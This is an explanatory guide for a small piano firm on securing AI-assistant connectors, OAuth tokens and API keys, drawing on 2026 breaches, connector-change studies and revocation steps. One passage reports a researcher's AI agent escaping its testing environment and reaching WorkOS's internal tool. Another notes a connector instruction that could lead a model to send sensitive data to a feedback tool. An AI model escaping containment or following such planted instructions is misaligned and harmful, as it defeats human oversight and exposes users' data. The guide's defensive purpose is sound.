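| Incident | What the attackers got first | What the stolen tokens or cookies allowed | Known extent | Earlier choice that would have reduced the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft Drift | Access to GitHub | Copying Salesforce data and reading a few mailboxes | More than 700 potentially affected organisations | Customers keep passwords and keys out of support cases |
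| Context.ai and Vercel | Logins from a Context.ai employee's computer | Taking over a Vercel employee's Google account | A limited subset of Vercel's customers, and possibly hundreds of Context.ai's users | Vercel requires an administrator's approval for new apps |
| Composio | Control of an internal AI tool | Whatever each account's owner had approved, mostly on GitHub | 5,042 connections, plus 5,241 API keys at risk | Composio keeps the tool away from systems that can reach tokens |
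| Claude logins | Cookies from users' computers | Using Claude as the account's owner | Some Claude users | Users remove connectors they no longer need |

Google's and Composio's counts aren't comparable, because Google counted organisations and Composio counted connections. One organisation can have thousands of connections, and a single connection can expose a whole customer list.

The person responsible also differs in nearly every row of the last column. Vercel could have prevented its employee's "Allow All" with one administrator setting, and Ngozi should look for the same setting at her email provider. Composio's customers couldn't have fixed its internal tool, so they could only have limited the damage by giving Composio fewer connections.

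Companies of this kind had more security incidents in autumn 2026. On 30 October, an outsider got into an internal tool at WorkOS, whose products include sign-in software and integrations for agents. In *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS traced the access to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its testing environment. A few days later, Arghire (2026) reported breaches at two more companies in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, and said that hackers had been stealing AI access tokens to run models at other people's expense.

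### Would it be safer to avoid intermediaries?

Arcade, which sells agent security, blames the Vercel breach on an old habit of keeping many long-lived, broad tokens in one place. Such a store is worth far more to an attacker than any one customer's tokens.

This is true, but the usual alternative for a small firm is a key in a configuration file on somebody's laptop. If 1,000 firms each keep a key this way and 2% of them lose it each year, that makes 20 victims a year. If one platform stores all 1,000 keys and has a 2% chance each year of losing every one, the average is still 20 victims a year, but all 1,000 firms are hit at once, about once in 50 years. For Ngozi the risk is 2% a year either way. These percentages are invented, and the real comparison depends on how much better the platform's security is and how much harder attackers try to break it.

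A breach also may not expose every connection. If the platform lost only 0.3% of its connections, the share Composio identified as stolen, Ngozi's yearly risk would fall to 2% × 0.3%, or 0.006%. This somewhat understates the risk, because the stolen connections weren't a random sample. Nearly all were for GitHub, so a GitHub user at Composio had a much higher risk than a calendar user.

Credentials stored on laptops get stolen too. The infostealers that took Claude sessions also collected credentials from other programs on the same computers, and the Vercel case started with a login stolen from an employee's computer. Trend Micro recommends storage built for secrets, which a good intermediary should have but a five-person firm usually doesn't.

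The strongest argument for intermediaries is that they can cancel many tokens quickly after a theft. Within four days, Composio had cancelled tokens at about 100 services and was alerting more than 50 providers, although it couldn't cancel most of the API keys that users had supplied. Individual developers are much slower, judging by the old but still working credentials that Truffle Security found in public code.

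Composio's customers drew different conclusions. Hyperagent turned off every connection that ran through Composio and began building its own. Its customers will have one fewer company to trust, but Hyperagent will have to protect the credentials itself. Mintlify ended its existing integrations with Composio but was looking for a secure way to restore the features.

For Okafor Pianos, the best choice is usually a connector run by the upstream service. The email provider already has the firm's mail, so using its connector doesn't give another company access to the mailboxes. If the service doesn't offer a connector, a careful intermediary is probably safer than a long-lived key on Martin's laptop.

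### What to ask a provider

**Who else will hold our tokens?** Context.ai's agents acted in users' applications through another company, and Hyperagent's agents did so through Composio. If the provider uses an integration platform, the remaining questions apply to that platform too.

**Who can make your systems decrypt a token?** Nearly every provider will say it encrypts tokens, and Vercel could have said so too, so asking only about encryption isn't enough. In a good answer, the provider names a separate service that holds the encryption keys and a short list of programs that may use it. After the attack, Composio announced plans to let customers hold their own encryption keys. A thief who copied the database would then have only unreadable text. But the provider still has to decrypt a token to use it, so an attacker inside the running system might get it at that moment. A firm with no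 technical staff could also lose its key and have to reconnect everything.

**Can anyone read a token or key after you have stored it?** Ideally, nobody can, including the customer and the provider's support staff. Composio said it would start showing API keys only once, at creation. It's also worth asking whether secrets are hidden by default, because many Vercel customers hadn't turned on an existing setting that hid them.

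**What do you log, and can we download it?** Each entry should include the time, the account, the action and the caller's network address. Composio published 24 addresses linked to its attacker, but customers could search for them only if their logs recorded addresses. The log should also go back far enough to cover the whole intrusion. Trend Micro says Google keeps OAuth activity logs for six months on many Workspace plans, which would cover the two months of the Vercel case but not a much longer intrusion.

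Even the most detailed provider log can't record calls that a thief makes with a copied token directly to the upstream service, because those calls never pass through the provider. Ngozi therefore needs the email provider's log too. In the Drift case, the attackers deleted the query jobs they had run in Salesforce, but Salesforce's logs survived.

**If an attacker takes over one customer's account or one internal tool, what else can they reach?** At Composio, a fault-reporting tool led to customers' tokens. At Vercel, according to Trend Micro's corrected account, the attacker needed separate access to each customer team, which limited the damage. The question is also worth asking about the provider's own AI agents, since Composio's monitoring tool and repair system both worked automatically.

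Some providers can also restrict a key to certain network addresses, so it fails if a thief uses it elsewhere. During the incident, Composio limited existing keys to addresses each customer had used in the previous two weeks. Some customers then got errors because they were on a VPN or their address had changed. If the overnight reminders run on a computer with a fixed address, the restriction suits them better than it suits the tuners' phones.

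**How soon will you tell us if you suspect a theft?** The word "suspect" matters because the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach under European data-protection law starts when the organisation becomes aware of it, as Trend Micro points out. Context.ai didn't recognise the token theft for about a month. According to Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, Klue noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June and informed customers through emails, meetings and its support site, but its chief executive's public account came a week later.

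Early notices also tend to understate the problem. Drift's breach seemed to affect only Salesforce until Google found that email tokens had been compromised too. Composio disclosed its breach the day it happened, but Hyperagent first heard that a few customers' GitHub tokens were affected and learned two days later that other tokens might be at risk. Vercel found more affected accounts after its first count. A customer who gets such a notice should assume the thief may have everything the provider held for them, even if the notice mentions only one service.

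A past breach isn't a good reason to reject a provider. How a provider handled its last incident is better evidence than a clean record, because a company that has never published an incident bulletin may have had no incidents or may not have noticed them. Composio's bulletin, for example, is unusually detailed.

### Ngozi asks about the mail connector

Ngozi sends the questions to the company that runs Martin's mail connector. A five-person firm can't negotiate a special contract, but it can choose another provider if the answers are poor.

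| Subject | The operator's answer | What Ngozi makes of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other companies | "We store all tokens ourselves" | Good, with one company fewer to check |
| Encryption | "Industry-standard encryption" | Doesn't say who can decrypt |
| Visibility | "Support staff can view a token to fix a fault" | Bad, because one stolen staff login could expose the mailbox |
| Logs | "30 days, on request" | Too short, since the Vercel attack took about two months |
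| Isolation | "Each customer has a separate encryption key" | Good, if support staff can't use all the keys |
| Notice | "As required by law" | Might mean after weeks of investigation |

She writes back to ask whether support staff can view a token without the customer's permission, and the operator says they can. The email provider has its own connector, which can search mail and save drafts, so she decides to move Martin to it. He loses a feature he liked that sorts invoices by supplier, and the old operator still has a working token for his mailbox.

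## Watch for changes and withdraw access

The old mail operator's token for Martin's mailbox will work until the email provider refuses it, so Ngozi has to withdraw that access. She also has to watch the connectors she keeps, because a connector can gain new tools after she approves it.

### How much connectors changed in six weeks

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked the connectors in both assistants from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of 2,517 (37%) changed. PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, so it benefits if the figures alarm customers. The nine minutes in the title is the average time between changes across both catalogues, and a single connector changes far less often.

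| Change | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools that write | 21 |
| Single tools that went from read-only to writing | 12 |

Many of these changes are probably harmless. A rewritten description may only correct a spelling mistake, and the study counts it all the same.

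Dropbox, the file-storage service, changed in several ways at once:

| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked as destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds instructions to the model's context | No | Yes |

A firm that approved this connector in mid-May, after checking that none of its tools was marked as destructive, had four such tools six weeks later. The figure of "0" scopes probably means that the connector didn't list its scopes, because it could already write at that point and so must have had some permission from Dropbox.

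Three connectors accounted for 57 of the 86 new scopes. Slack's went from 1 scope to 34, that of Brex, a company-card provider, added 16, and Dropbox's added 8. Most of the connectors that changed added no new permissions.

The instructions in the fourth row of the first table come from a field that ChatGPT introduced during the period. Connector developers can use this field to tell the model how to behave, and most use it to help the model choose the right tool. But Aleph's connector includes an instruction to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete, and PromptArmor points out that the feedback could contain sensitive data from the user's work.

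Connectors for customer records change too. HubSpot has let its Claude connector update records and read a company's past communication with a customer. If Ngozi's customer-records provider did the same, a tool she had approved for looking up addresses could start returning old emails as well.

### The chance that one of five has changed

If each connector has a 37% chance of changing in six weeks, it has a 63% chance of staying the same. For someone with five connectors, the chance that at least one changes is:

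1 − 0.63⁵ = 1 − 0.099 ≈ 90%

This assumes that the connectors change independently, but they may not. ChatGPT's new field led hundreds of developers to change their connectors within weeks of each other. A company that runs several connectors may also update them all on the same day. Such clustering makes it more likely that all five stay the same or that several change together. If all five always changed together, the chance would be only 37%.

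Some connectors also change much more often than others. One change every nine minutes is about 6,700 changes in six weeks, and the 18 busiest vendors made 1,898 of them, or 28%. Those vendors include Slack, GitHub, Dropbox and QuickBooks, so a firm that uses well-known services should expect more changes than average.

The 37% is probably too low for connectors present from the start. Claude's and ChatGPT's catalogues together contained 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so many of the 2,517 must have arrived partway through and had less time to change. If all 931 that changed were among the original 1,442, the rate would be 65%, and the chance that at least one of five connectors changed would be over 99%.

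A serious change is much less likely, as only 21 of the 2,517 (0.8%) went from read-only to writing. If that rate stays the same, the chance that at least one of five average connectors makes this change is about 4% in six weeks and about 30% in a year. The risk is higher for a connector that is still read-only, because many of the 2,517 could already write and so couldn't make this change.

### Which changes bring a new consent screen

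A consent screen covers scopes, so whether a new tool needs fresh approval depends on what the user has already granted.

| Change | New consent? |
| --- | --- |
| A new tool that the existing scopes cover | No |
| A new tool that needs another scope | Yes, before the tool works |
| A rewritten description or new instructions to the model | No |
| A different AI model behind a tool | No |

Suppose that in May Martin approves "see, edit, share and delete all your calendars" for a connector that can only search. If its developer adds a delete tool in July, the tool works at once because Martin has already agreed to deletion. If he had approved only the read-only scope, the tool would fail until he approved deletion on a new consent screen. With narrow scopes, users therefore also find out when a connector starts to do more.

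A change to Claude's Microsoft 365 connector did need consent. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the connector gained tools on 7 July to send email, manage calendar events, and create and update files. Before anyone could use them, administrators had to approve the new permissions in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, and turn on the tools in Claude.

Sometimes the user has to start the new approval. Lattice's *Why recently added tools may be missing* tells users of the company's HR software to disconnect and sign in again if a new tool needs a scope their connection lacks. Lucid, which makes diagram software, told users who were missing diagram tools that they shouldn't need to re-authorize, because the scopes hadn't changed.

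The assistant's own rules can add a second check. In Claude, the developer of a listed connector can add a tool by updating the server, without a new submission to Anthropic. Anthropic reviews changes to the tool names on the directory page, but the developer makes those separately, so the page may be out of date. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that there was no scheduled re-review and that Claude would pick up new tools the next time it connected.

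GovTribe, which runs a connector for government-contract data, tells its customers that new tools are off in Claude until the customer turns them on. Both accounts could be true if Claude finds a new tool at once but leaves the user to enable it. Ngozi can check this for her own connectors by looking at the setting of the next new tool.

ChatGPT is stricter about custom connectors in company workspaces. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of a connector's tools and their inputs when an administrator approves it. When the administrator refreshes that copy on an Enterprise or Edu plan, new tools start switched off and changes to existing tools appear beside the old version. But nobody tells the administrator when a refresh is due, so a tool may start to fail with an error message that doesn't mention an update.

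For apps from ChatGPT's directory, the administrator's choice about new actions matters more. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* warns that "Disable new actions" doesn't turn off actions that were already on or cancel permissions the upstream service has granted. An administrator who picks this setting after an unwelcome change still has to turn off the new tool and remove the scope.

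### Connectors that call another AI service

PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* looked at all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and found that 189 (39%) appear to pass requests to a second AI service. Only 386 of 7,517 tools (about 5%) appear to do so. PromptArmor judged how likely each tool was to do this but didn't measure where the data went, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

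One of its examples is Zoom's tool for searching recorded meetings. Zoom may send a user's search, including anything sensitive in it, to any of twelve outside companies, which together run ten families of AI models. The user has approved Claude and Zoom but may never have heard of these companies.

A developer can replace the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name, inputs or scopes, so comparing this month's list of tools with last month's won't reveal the change. Ngozi can ask each operator which AI companies receive data from its tools and whether it will announce changes. For the customer records, she should get the answers in writing.

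### Keep an inventory

An inventory lists every connection, the credential it uses and where to end it. Ngozi should start with the upstream services' own lists of connected apps and API keys, because the assistant's settings show only the assistant's connections. She can then add anything that appears only in the assistant, such as open servers.

| Connection | Credential | What it can change | Where to end the access | Who checks it |
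| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail, old operator | Martin's OAuth tokens | Drafts and sent mail | Email provider's settings | Martin |
| Mail, email provider's own connector | Martin's sign-in | Drafts | Email provider's settings | Martin |
| Calendar and files | A sign-in for each person | Appointments | Email provider's settings, for each person | Martin |
| Customer records | A sign-in for each person | Nothing, with the present tools | Customer-records company's settings | Ngozi |
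| Overnight reminders | A key for the job's own account | Nothing | Customer-records company's API keys page | Ngozi |
| First customer-records key | A key from Ngozi's own account | Everything Ngozi can change | Customer-records company's API keys page | Ngozi |
| Piano-age lookup | None | Nothing | The assistant's settings | The tuner who added it |
| Supplier's order form | A login in Martin's browser | Orders | The supplier's website | Martin |

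The sixth row lists a key that Ngozi stopped using when everyone got a separate sign-in. She never deleted it, and it still gives access to every payment history.

Beside each row, she notes the date, the number of tools and which of them can write or delete. Once a month, whoever is responsible compares each connector's page with these notes. An increase in the number of tools, a new tool that can write or a longer list of scopes is a reason to look more closely. For a firm with eight connections, the monthly check should take less than half an hour.

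Larger organisations have more help, but no single list covers everything they need. In Claude's Enterprise plan, an administrator can open "View effective role" to see which connectors a person may use, but this isn't a list of those the person has connected. Anthropic also says its connector permissions don't cover connectors that members run on their own computers. LaunchNotes, which makes software for product announcements, says Claude Code users can add its connector without their organisation's approval.

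An assistant's record of an approval can also be out of date. ChatGPT marks a Microsoft permission as "Approved" if the last approval through ChatGPT succeeded. An Entra administrator may have revoked the permission since then, so OpenAI advises checking it in Entra.

### Grants an administrator can't see

An employee can connect a personal AI agent to a work account, and the firm's own assistant has no record of it. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), an article that promotes managing such agents instead of blocking them, describes several ways in. They differ in what the upstream service can show an administrator:

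| How the employee connects the agent | What the administrator may find |
| --- | --- |
| Clicks "Allow" on a consent screen | The agent in the list of connected apps |
| Saves a work password in the agent's browser | Ordinary sign-ins under the employee's name |
| Gives the agent an API key | A key on the API keys page, if administrators can see other people's keys |
| Runs the agent on a laptop that is already signed in | Nothing new at the service |

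Even the first row can be misleading if the firm uses Claude and a tuner also has a personal Claude account, because the email provider may list both connections under the same name. Wroblewski (2026) explained in an answer on Atlassian's user forum that Atlassian's controls filter connectors by domain, and personal and company Claude accounts share one. Ngozi's rule that she must approve new apps has the same weakness, because once she has approved Claude for the firm, a tuner may be able to connect a personal account without asking.

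The assistants' makers can tell a company's accounts from outside ones. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a setting that stops outside Claude accounts from connecting to 21 services with a company email address. OpenAI offers a similar setting to Enterprise customers who request it from its support team. Neither setting removes existing connections, so administrators still have to look for older grants. Claude administrators also get no notice of blocked attempts. If a service doesn't identify the account's owner to Claude, the connection goes through.

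PromptArmor's *How to Prevent Use of Claude Personal Accounts in Your Org* adds that nothing stops an employee from uploading the firm's files to an account under a personal email address. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a further barrier, in which the company's network marks all traffic to Claude and Anthropic refuses accounts that aren't on the company's list. It works only on that network, so it doesn't cover the tuners at Okafor Pianos for most of the week, when they are on mobile data.

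All of these settings except OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary connector controls need an Enterprise plan, which a firm of five is unlikely to buy. Ngozi will probably learn more by asking her colleagues. They are more likely to mention the assistant they tried in spring if she makes it clear that nobody is in trouble. Deleting an agent's app from a phone doesn't cancel the agent's access, so anyone who has tried one should also remove it from the email provider's list of connected apps.

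### Disconnect, revoke and rotate

Disconnecting a connector removes it from the agent. Revoking a credential makes the service reject it, and rotating a credential replaces it with a new one. People often disconnect a connector and assume they have also revoked its credential.

| Action | What it stops | What may still work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnect in the assistant | The assistant's use of the connector | The operator's token for the upstream account, any API key, and copies of either |
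| Revoke at the upstream service | New access with the revoked token or key | An access token that hasn't expired, at some services; other keys and sessions |
| Rotate | Dependence on the old credential | The old credential, until someone revokes it |

When a user disconnects a connector in Claude, Anthropic deletes its own tokens for that connector. Anthropic says users can also revoke access separately in the other service's settings. In *Disconnect from Claude*, PriceLabs asks its customers to disconnect in both PriceLabs and Claude for a full removal.

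How an operator handles a disconnection depends on how its developers wrote the connector. *Disconnect*, from the integration platform company Membrane, says developers can add optional code that revokes the token when a user disconnects. Without that code, Membrane erases its copy of the credential but doesn't notify the upstream service, so a thief who copied the token earlier can still use it.

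Another reason to revoke a token before erasing it is that a program normally has to send the token to the service to revoke it, which it can't do after deleting its only copy. If that happens, the user can still remove the app in the service's settings.

None of the three actions gets back data that has already left the account. Some connectors in Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, keep a searchable index of a user's files. If one user disconnects, they can no longer use the connector, but the index stays on Mistral's servers. A user who disconnects because the connector read the wrong folder also has to ask for the index to be deleted.

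If nobody has stolen the key, the safest order is to create a new key, switch the program to it, run a test, and only then delete the old one. This keeps the program running, but both keys work for a while, and it is easy to forget to delete the old one, as Ngozi did. Before deleting her first customer-records key, she checks the log for requests that still use it and finds none from the past month. She deletes the key and asks the person who set up the connector to send one request with it, which the service refuses with a 401 error.

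### What Composio could and couldn't revoke

Composio's bulletin on the May 2026 attack also shows how revocation works in practice.

Deleting a connection in Composio didn't guarantee that its token would stop working. Composio told customers to use a separate revoke function, which asks the upstream service to cancel the token. Its advice for API keys was "Rotate, don't just delete".

Composio could not cancel most API keys, because few services let an outside company do so. It canceled keys at a handful, including Vercel and Cloudflare. Elsewhere, owners had to replace their keys at the service that had issued them. Many of those owners were customers of Composio's customers, so the request to replace a key had to reach them through a developer.

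Composio also said that the connections it couldn't revoke were under 5% of the total. Its other figures imply 1.4 to 2 million active connections, so 5% would be 70,000 to 100,000. The percentage is hard to reconcile with the trouble over API keys, unless few connections used keys or Composio counted only OAuth connections.

Some of the exceptions occurred because Google refused to revoke tokens for apps that a company's administrator had approved for everyone, and for apps whose OAuth client (the app's registration with Google) had been deleted or disabled. The tokens still passed Google's validity check, and the customer's administrator had to remove the app in the Google Workspace console. A developer who reacts to a theft by deleting the client first may therefore lose the usual way to cancel its tokens.

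A firm shouldn't rely on its connector's operator to withdraw access. Ngozi can remove an app at her email provider in a minute, without waiting for the operator to investigate. The removal works even if the operator has lost control of its systems.

### When you suspect a leak

Suppose the old mail operator writes to Ngozi before she has removed its access. Somebody may have copied its customers' tokens, and it is "still investigating". She does the following, in this order:

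| Step | What Ngozi does | How she checks that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Removes the operator's app from Martin's account at the email provider | The app is gone from the list, and the log shows no successful request from it an hour later |
| 2 | Downloads the provider's log and asks the operator for its own | Both files open, and both start before the earliest suspicious date |
| 3 | Looks for anything a thief could have added, such as a forwarding rule, another app or an API key | Martin can explain every rule, app and key that remains |
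| 4 | Replaces passwords and keys that appeared in Martin's mail, and signs him out of the assistant on every device | The old passwords and keys fail, and each device asks him to sign in |
| 5 | Disconnects the old connector from the assistant | Its tools no longer appear |
| 6 | Connects the email provider's own connector | It finds a test email, and the provider lists no other mail connector |

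Ngozi revokes access first. If she began with step 5, the connector would disappear from Martin's screen, but the thief could keep reading with the copied token. She waits an hour before the check in step 1 in case an access token is still valid, or longer if the provider's tokens last longer.

Martin can't test the old token himself because he has never seen it, so the log is the best evidence he can get. A refused request from the operator's app after the removal is a good sign, because it shows that somebody tried the token and the provider rejected it. An empty log might just mean that nobody has tried the token.

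The logs come second because the operator keeps its own for only 30 days. If the provider's log shows which messages the thief opened, Ngozi can concentrate on those in step 4. Otherwise she has to assume the thief read everything the token allowed.

If Martin's mail mentions where customers leave their spare keys, changing the password won't protect those customers. Somebody has to phone them and ask them to move the keys, and Martin should tick off each name as he goes.

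The steps for replacing a leaked API key go in a different order from those for a planned replacement. Ngozi should delete the old key at once and then create the new one, even though the job stops in between. If the key for the overnight reminders leaked, deleting it would at worst mean a night without reminders and some phone calls the next morning. A hospital or a payment company might reasonably leave the old key active for a few minutes to keep a service running while it installs the new one.

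### When someone leaves

Felix, one of the tuners, is leaving on Friday. Nobody suspects him of anything, so Ngozi has time to find out what depends on his accounts before she closes them.

| Step | What Ngozi does | How she checks that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, a week before | Lists his connections, keys and automatic jobs, and gives each job a new owner | Each job runs once without using his account |
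| 2, Friday afternoon | Suspends his account at the email provider | His assistant can no longer search his mail, calendar or files |
| 3 | Closes his account at the customer-records company | His assistant can no longer find a test customer |
| 4 | Deletes the keys he created, and replaces any shared key he could have copied | The old keys fail, and the reminders still go out that night |
| 5 | Removes him from the firm's assistant | He is gone from the member list and can't open the workspace |
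| 6, a month later | Searches both services' logs for his name | There are no successful requests after Friday |

Ngozi closes Felix's accounts at the services before she removes him from the assistant. Closing them cuts off any personal agents he has connected, including any she doesn't know about, because the services refuse requests made in his name. Doing this first also lets her use his assistant for the checks in steps 2 and 3. He can run the two searches before he goes home, and if one still succeeds, she checks it again after his access token should have expired.

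She suspends the email account and leaves deletion for later, because the firm may still need his correspondence with customers.

If a company uses an identity provider, disabling the work login can replace several of these steps, but Anthropic notes that only some connectors support this. The other connectors need the same steps as Felix's accounts, and keys and local connectors need to be checked separately.

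A month later, the customer-records log shows three failed sign-ins under Felix's name, all at 6 a.m. on the Saturday after he left. He had saved his password in a personal agent's browser so the agent could send him each day's addresses, and had forgotten about it.
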